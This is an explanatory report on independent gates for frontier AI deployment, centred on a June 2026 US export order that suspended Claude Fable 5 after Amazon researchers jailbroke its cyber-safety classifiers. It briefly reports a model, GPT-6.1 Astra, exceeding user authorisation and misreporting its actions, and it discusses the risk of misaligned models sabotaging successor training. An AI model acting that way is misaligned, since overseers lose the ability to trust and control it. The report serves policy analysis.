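# Cloud companies, chips and government testers as independent gates on AI deployment

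## What a deployment gate is and where one could stand

A deployment gate is a point at which someone must approve an artificial intelligence (AI) model before it can be used. The company that trains the model (its developer) normally controls this gate. Its staff test the model, and its executives weigh the results and choose the release date. Most of the debate about gates concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The worry is that a developer will release one with weak safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network, for example. A gate is independent if the developer can neither make nor overrule its decision. The candidates to control an independent gate are the makers of AI chips, the cloud companies that rent out those chips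 and sell access to models, and the government bodies that test models.

Other industries have had independent gates for decades. American drug companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes, Sanger (2026) notes in an article on the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Sanger adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models it will help to create. The comparison is limited because drug regulators can use settled trial methods, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes that its field lacks technical standards for testing what frontier models can do. It also concedes that few outside organisations could run such tests rigorously.

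### Information, judgement and the power to stop

A working gate needs information about the model, a judgement on that information, and the power to keep the model out of use if the judgement is unfavourable. When a developer acts as its own gate, one company has all three. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, in-house experts gather the evidence and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and, based on it, what Anthropic may develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, are told of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rival models already pose.

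An evaluator can have some of these parts without the others. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but its scaling policy leaves the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. METR therefore has information and its own judgement, but it can stop a release only by embarrassing the company.

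A company that rents out AI chips is in nearly the reverse position, since it can cut a customer off but knows rather little about what the customer is building. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what such a company could learn from the billing records and basic technical data it already holds. The company can identify the customer and measure how much compute (computing power) a job uses. With some further work, it can probably tell whether the job is a large training run or the everyday running of a finished model. It cannot find out what data went into training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

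A compute provider that refused to run a model would usually be acting on someone else's judgement. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which check identities and deny boarding to passengers who break specified rules, and to banks, which keep records and block illicit payments under anti-money-laundering standards. In both cases a public authority wrote the rules. One of their examples, refusing to run an unlicensed model, also depends on someone having examined the model and decided whether to license it.

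### The supply chain

Chip makers, of which Nvidia is the best known, are at the top of the supply chain. They design the specialised processors that frontier models need by the tens of thousands. They handle hardware and orders for it, and ordinarily can't see the models that run on a chip after it ships.

Compute providers come next. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and smaller rivals buy the chips, house them in data centres and rent them out. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could have four roles in regulation: securing models against theft, recording who used how much compute, verifying customers and some facts about their workloads, and enforcing rules by restricting access.

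The developer rents or owns that compute, trains the model on it and builds the safeguards. It holds the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and knows far more about the model than anyone else in the chain.

Many business customers buy access to models through a cloud company's model platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, and never deal with the developer directly. The cloud company manages the catalogue and customer accounts, and it can decline to list a model or take one down. The user, a person or firm at the end of the chain, sees what the model does in practice but can stop only their own use of it.

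Government testers are outside the supply chain, since they handle neither chips nor customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) get access to a model, test its abilities and safeguards, and report what they find. AISI says an independent evaluation offers "a snapshot of a given system's capabilities and vulnerabilities". This is a modest claim, since a developer can keep changing the model after the evaluation.

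These layers are distinct on paper, but some companies own more than one. Google trains frontier models and runs one of the largest clouds, and Meta supplies much of its own compute. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, and they insist that a developer should not escape a rule by describing its computing as internal. Google Cloud would not be a meaningfully independent gate on Google's models, because Google would be deciding whether to refuse itself. Amazon is a separate company from Anthropic, but it has a commercial stake in running Anthropic's models.

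### Forms of deployment

An AI model usually comes into use in stages. The developer's own staff use it first, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The developer may then give selected partners access under contract. Next, it sells access through an app or an interface that other companies' software can call, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Some developers publish the weights instead, and anyone with enough chips can then run the open-weight model without going through the developer or a platform again.

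A gate at release does not cover use inside the developer, where some of the worst risks may lie. Anthropic's policy addresses the risk that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what its makers intended, commits sabotage. Anthropic expects this risk to apply mostly within major AI companies in the near term, because such a model could interfere there with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge them. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed in public, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days, but the model will already be in use by then. In 2026, developers' agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) did harm outside the companies during testing and training, before any release. Sanger observes that the companies discovered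 virtually all such cases only afterwards.

Developers also hold the stages to different standards. The 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy required intensive adversarial testing before general access, but required access controls and monitoring instead for internal use and sufficiently trusted customers. This is defensible because a few hundred known users are easier to monitor than millions of strangers. But a report that a model passed means little unless it specifies the use the model passed for.

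A gatekeeper can act before or after a model is released. Heim and colleagues' examples of enforcement include a compute provider refusing a model that lacks a licence and disabling one that has begun to behave like a computer worm. Requiring approval before release delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and the gatekeeper has only test results to judge by. A recall can draw on evidence from real use, but by then some of the damage has already happened, and firms that built products on the model lose access at short notice. Recall is possible when users pay for access, which can be switched off, but not when the weights have been published, because nobody can collect the copies.

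Whether a gate is compulsory matters as much as when it applies. A voluntary gate binds a developer only for as long as the developer wants it to. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), its signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord gives no one the power to hold back the next model from a signatory that misses a deadline. A compulsory gate needs legal authority, which the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had.

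### What independence requires

The outside evaluators who have started working inside AI companies since September 2026 cannot stop a release, so they are not deployment gates. But their contracts are the best evidence of how hard it is to arrange independence, because the parties have had to agree on who pays, who chooses and who has the final say.

Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), in which Anthropic also admits that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though the company says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a stricter test for the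 outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not be teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. Few specialist evaluators of frontier models could easily meet that last condition, because there are so few developers to evaluate.

The developers also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes to be chosen again has a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic must get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for its Risk Report reviewers, which is some check, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

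The final say over what evaluators publish has caused the most trouble. Two people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over it (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, republished in The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought no approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic now has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without it and publicly dispute any redaction it demands.

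OpenAI signed up four assessors in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They do not let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but they bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond the approved list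 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Any developer that controls what an assessor sees has a good deal of influence over the assessment, even if it never edits a word.

A compute provider that turns a customer away gives up revenue, perhaps to a competitor. The customers Heim and colleagues have in mind run workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A government tester gets its budget from the state and has no such revenue to lose, but it still has a political interest. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that testers inside the US executive branch have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer, but no incentive to look for one that secretly favours the executive branch. A gatekeeper therefore needs more than independence from the developer, though that is the quality that defines an independent gate.

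### Developers' own release rules

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The original policy used if-then rules: if a model reached a stated level of ability, for instance in biology, Anthropic had to put stated safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

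Anthropic dropped that pledge in the rewrite of 24 February 2026. It now promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can show strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. In other circumstances, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

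In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old rules had pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. But it also said the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. An outside gatekeeper would face the same problem. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

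Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first opposed the rewrite but came to mostly favour it. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. But the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, and Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A pledge with burdensome requirements also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had triggered them. However, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises.

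The main argument for relying on developers is that they have most of the expertise. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) acknowledges this, though it argues that the expertise should spread outside the companies. Developers can also intervene during training or internal use, long before outsiders hear of a model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous checks that could withstand deception.

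But the company bound by the rules can rewrite them. Anthropic revised its policy four times between the February rewrite and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed how it defines a capability threshold. The company explained each change, and all of them may have been made in good faith, but no outsider had to agree. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until outside review becomes routine. Anthropic says in the policy that its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments are adequate.

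Developers sometimes decide against releasing their own models. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It had become more persistent on hard tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between that persistence and staying within bounds. OpenAI went further than a written commitment by giving up a planned launch, but it did so after a summer of public incidents, when a bad release would have harmed it unusually badly. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse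 than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not say which two, so an outsider cannot tell how narrowly the model failed or whether a rival's model would have passed.

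## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, out of use after Anthropic had decided to release it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously forced a developer to suspend general access to a model. The Commerce Department used an export control, which legally restricts supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Anthropic could not overrule the decision, so the department was an independent gate on the model's deployment for 18 days.

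### Release and the Amazon report

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when a request or answer appears to involve help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on this problem in the month before launch.

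The US government tested Fable 5 before its public release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic didn't say which American agency took part. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company claimed that the government had approved Fable 5 for deployment. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and that they had not objected.

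Both versions come from Anthropic's side. An approval would have had little legal weight, because the executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for showing models to the government in advance, with no licence to grant or refuse. Officials still considered the launch important. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (FOX Business, 2026) cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case.

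Researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak within two days of the release, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. Accounts differ on how the government heard. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials that had been scheduled to discuss something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' frontier models. On this account, the government learned of the flaw partly by luck. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports instead that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration. Axios adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and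 Friday morning.

The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to help review the finding. The NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

### The order of 12 June

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official calling the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source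 close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and imposed the requirement "until further notice". The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that President Trump had approved the decision.

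Anthropic switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. because the order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order's terms would have let American users keep both models. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Officials gave several reasons over the following days. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed the jailbreak and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official complained to FOX Business of Anthropic's "recklessness" and a loss of trust. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds a concern that China could copy the model by training another model on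 its answers, a technique called distillation.

The jailbreak probably triggered the order but was not its only cause. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order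 as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties.

### How an export control reaches a model on a server

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

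The order could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but staff on temporary visas, including many of Anthropic's researchers, generally do.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will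 reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Whether these powers cover an online model depends on what Anthropic is alleged to be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possible exports. The model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign staff who work with them, possibly including the people needed to fix the jailbreak. The model's answers might also count, since the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer could help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. Use of the model is the most doubtful of the three.

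BIS itself had taken the position that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that power.

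The government might answer that distillation lets a user extract a model's abilities without access to the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The deemed export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, but expressly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code. Distillation is a similarly laborious kind of extraction. The essay also points out that the letter relied on a clause about military intelligence in particular countries but restricted every foreign national.

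Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text of the letter was public, found the legal basis plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order thrown out, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The department lifted the order a week later.

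### Objections from Congress and security researchers

Four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had judged other public models by the same standard. They also asked what would get the order lifted and who would decide.

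Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal agreement. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body.

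Security specialists mainly disputed the factual basis for the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that had more than 80 signatures on Sunday 14 June. Two days later it had nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reports that the signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the jailbreak had unlocked only ordinary defensive work. In their view, the order took good tools away from defenders while attackers could still use whatever they liked. The signatories included security leaders at companies that use these tools, who have relevant expertise and an interest in getting the models back.

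### What the jailbreak unlocked

All sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about what the researchers could do afterwards. FOX Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, and Sacks spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic says that, in the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable.

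These results are good evidence that nothing in the Amazon report needed a model as strong as Fable 5. They are weaker evidence of how far the jailbreak could have gone, because a test on easy vulnerabilities cannot show whether the technique would have worked on hard ones. Anthropic says it would not have, because the technique unlocked only one borderline behaviour. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted the product back on sale. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents.

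The public evidence on the other side is thinner. The NSA's view reached the press through unnamed people, and it concerned whether the guardrails could be removed, not how much an attacker would gain. CAISI, which Kessler credited with assessing models, seems to have been less alarmed, if Anthropic's account is fair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order, and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

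Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. They block requests that are plainly harmful, ambiguous, or probably harmless, and Anthropic calls the last group a safety margin. A jailbreak that works only on requests in this margin gets past the classifiers but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Anthropic says the Amazon finding was of this kind. An official who knows only that a blocked request got through would have trouble telling it from a serious breach.

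### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and talks went on almost daily. It was unclear what would satisfy the government. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, although many security experts say no model has them. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

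On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The more dangerous model therefore returned first, but only to known users. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

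Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to bring it back to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. It returned to those platforms soon afterwards. Wider access to Mythos 5 still depended on talks with the government.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic says it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions.

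### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argues that the industry has no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is, which leaves developers unsure what to fix first and governments unsure when to act. The company has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria and is drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
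| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on a single prompt or within a try or two |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and online |

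The Amazon finding would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right, and low on breadth if the technique unlocked only one behaviour. It may score higher on discoverability. FOX Business reports that five other companies testing the release also found a workaround, which, if true, suggests that one wasn't especially hard to find.

The scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about on 12 June, but it would not have settled what to do, because the draft does not specify what score would justify withdrawing a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The developer therefore still decides how severe a jailbreak is and how to respond. The partners drafting the standard are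 hardly neutral either, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government on 30 June. Before broadly releasing any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic engineers will help them test both. It will tell agencies quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work with government and other developers towards a common, voluntary security standard.

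Early access should help, because one outside report is less likely to frighten a government that has tested the model thoroughly. But Anthropic didn't promise to wait for the agencies' agreement, and it set no minimum period for their tests. Its promises give the government information but leave the release decision with Anthropic, unless the government uses export controls again.

### Amazon's part

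Amazon found the jailbreak in a model that it sold through its own cloud. It had invested at least $13 billion in the model's developer, Anthropic, and also supplied it with compute. A shutdown was bad for Amazon as a seller and as an investor, which makes its warning more credible than a rival developer's would have been. Another cloud company with the same interests could decide to say nothing. One engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Publicly, Amazon said only that governments often consult it on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

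Amazon knew more than most outsiders because it had skilled researchers and access to the finished product. It could presumably have stopped selling Fable 5, but customers would still have had the model through Google, Microsoft and Anthropic's own apps. Telling the government was the way to reach all of these sellers at once. After that, Amazon had no control over the result, and it stepped back from the negotiations.

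The other companies in the supply chain had little to do, because Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic and the models also disappeared from the cloud platforms when Anthropic switched them off. AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch but had no say in the order. The ban on foreign persons, read literally, also covered AISI.

Business customers had to search their own software for hidden uses of the models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company could break the rules if an internal tool automatically sent a foreign employee's request to one of the models.

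### Stopping a model within hours

The shutdown came less than five hours after Lutnick's letter, which shows that a government can get a widely used frontier model out of circulation in an evening. By the government's own account, hours of requests had achieved nothing before the letter compelled the shutdown by threatening criminal penalties.

The speed depended on circumstances that another case might lack. Anthropic is an American company with staff and assets that the government can reach, and it kept the weights on servers where it could cut off access. An order to the developer of an open-weight model would leave every downloaded copy running. Such an order might also fail legally, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the findings in the Amazon report, stayed in use throughout.

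The complete shutdown was also partly an accident. Export controls restrict foreigners, and this one stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. A developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could have cut off the foreign ones and kept selling at home. Anthropic also kept the weights during the shutdown, and the order didn't stop its American staff from using them. Export controls are therefore poorly suited to dangers that arise inside the developer, or to harm that Americans do to other Americans.

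### Stopping a model without an agreed test

The case for acting first is stronger than most of the order's critics acknowledge. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out an export lawyer's view that the government should stop a possible export before settling the technical merits. If the jailbreak had opened the full abilities of Mythos 5 to anyone with an account, every day of delay would have given attackers time to use them. A few days offline would do little harm by comparison, and the government had to decide before it could know whether the jailbreak had opened those abilities.

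However, that argument justifies a short hold followed by a prompt decision. Settling the merits took 18 days. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but without published criteria, an applicant couldn't know what would earn one. No independent body could review the evidence. Anthropic could negotiate with the department that had issued the order, and a customer could go to court. A hold that lapsed after a few days unless the government produced its evidence would have given much of the same protection with less disruption.

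The order mostly hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic said it recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than 150 organisations had been getting access to Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. Allied governments also lost access, while foreign adversaries were being kept out by Anthropic before the order, according to Axios. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a presidential memorandum the previous week had directed that no company should be able to switch off AI systems that American forces depend on. The United States had now forced a company to cut off American allies in this way. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country in that position could be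 "unplugged overnight".

The lack of a threshold also limits what other developers can learn from the case. Anthropic had involved the government in testing and told it the launch date, but neither step prevented the order. Anthropic argues that if a narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because every known safeguard has some weakness. An administration official told Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would now have to go through the administration, but a developer can't easily tell whether its own model qualifies. A rival that found a minor flaw in another developer's model would also have a reason to report it as a major one.

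None of this proves that the order was wrong on the facts, since judging that would require seeing what the NSA saw. But it does make the order hard to defend to anyone outside the government, especially given the history of conflict with Anthropic. Commerce was fully independent of Anthropic but not of an administration that was already fighting the company in court, and nobody outside that administration had to agree to the order before it took effect.

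Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, under a law with a transparent and fair process. For now, the threat of another letter gives the government some of that power. Kessler told the House in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route. But the threat is only as strong as the legal theory behind it, and Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. A developer with less to lose in Washington, or more confidence in its lawyers, could challenge the next letter in court and ask a judge to suspend it while the model stays online.

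## Proposals to make cloud companies check who rents their chips

The order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic switched off its own models. If a developer refused, or the government couldn't identify it, someone else would have to act, and the company renting out the chips is an obvious candidate. In 2023 two researchers proposed a way to prepare compute providers for this role, using a design taken from banking.

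### The banking model

Before opening an account, a bank must find out who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank keeps records, asks about odd-looking transactions, reports suspicious ones to the authorities and blocks illegal payments. These duties are called customer checks, or "know your customer". Banks examine riskier customers more closely and may commission an intelligence report on their owners.

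*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips to verify their customers' identities. At the time, American cloud companies could rent out even the most advanced chips without doing this. This left a gap in US export controls, because Chinese companies that could not buy those chips could rent time on them. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to learn early about very large training runs, including American ones, so that it could discuss the risks with the developers.

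One proposal would have the government set a threshold in total operations, and cloud providers would check only the customers above it. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations. For customers above the threshold, providers would gather information, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile specified by the government. The Commerce Department would build a team to run the scheme and revise the threshold as training became more efficient. The United States would also press other countries to adopt the same rules.

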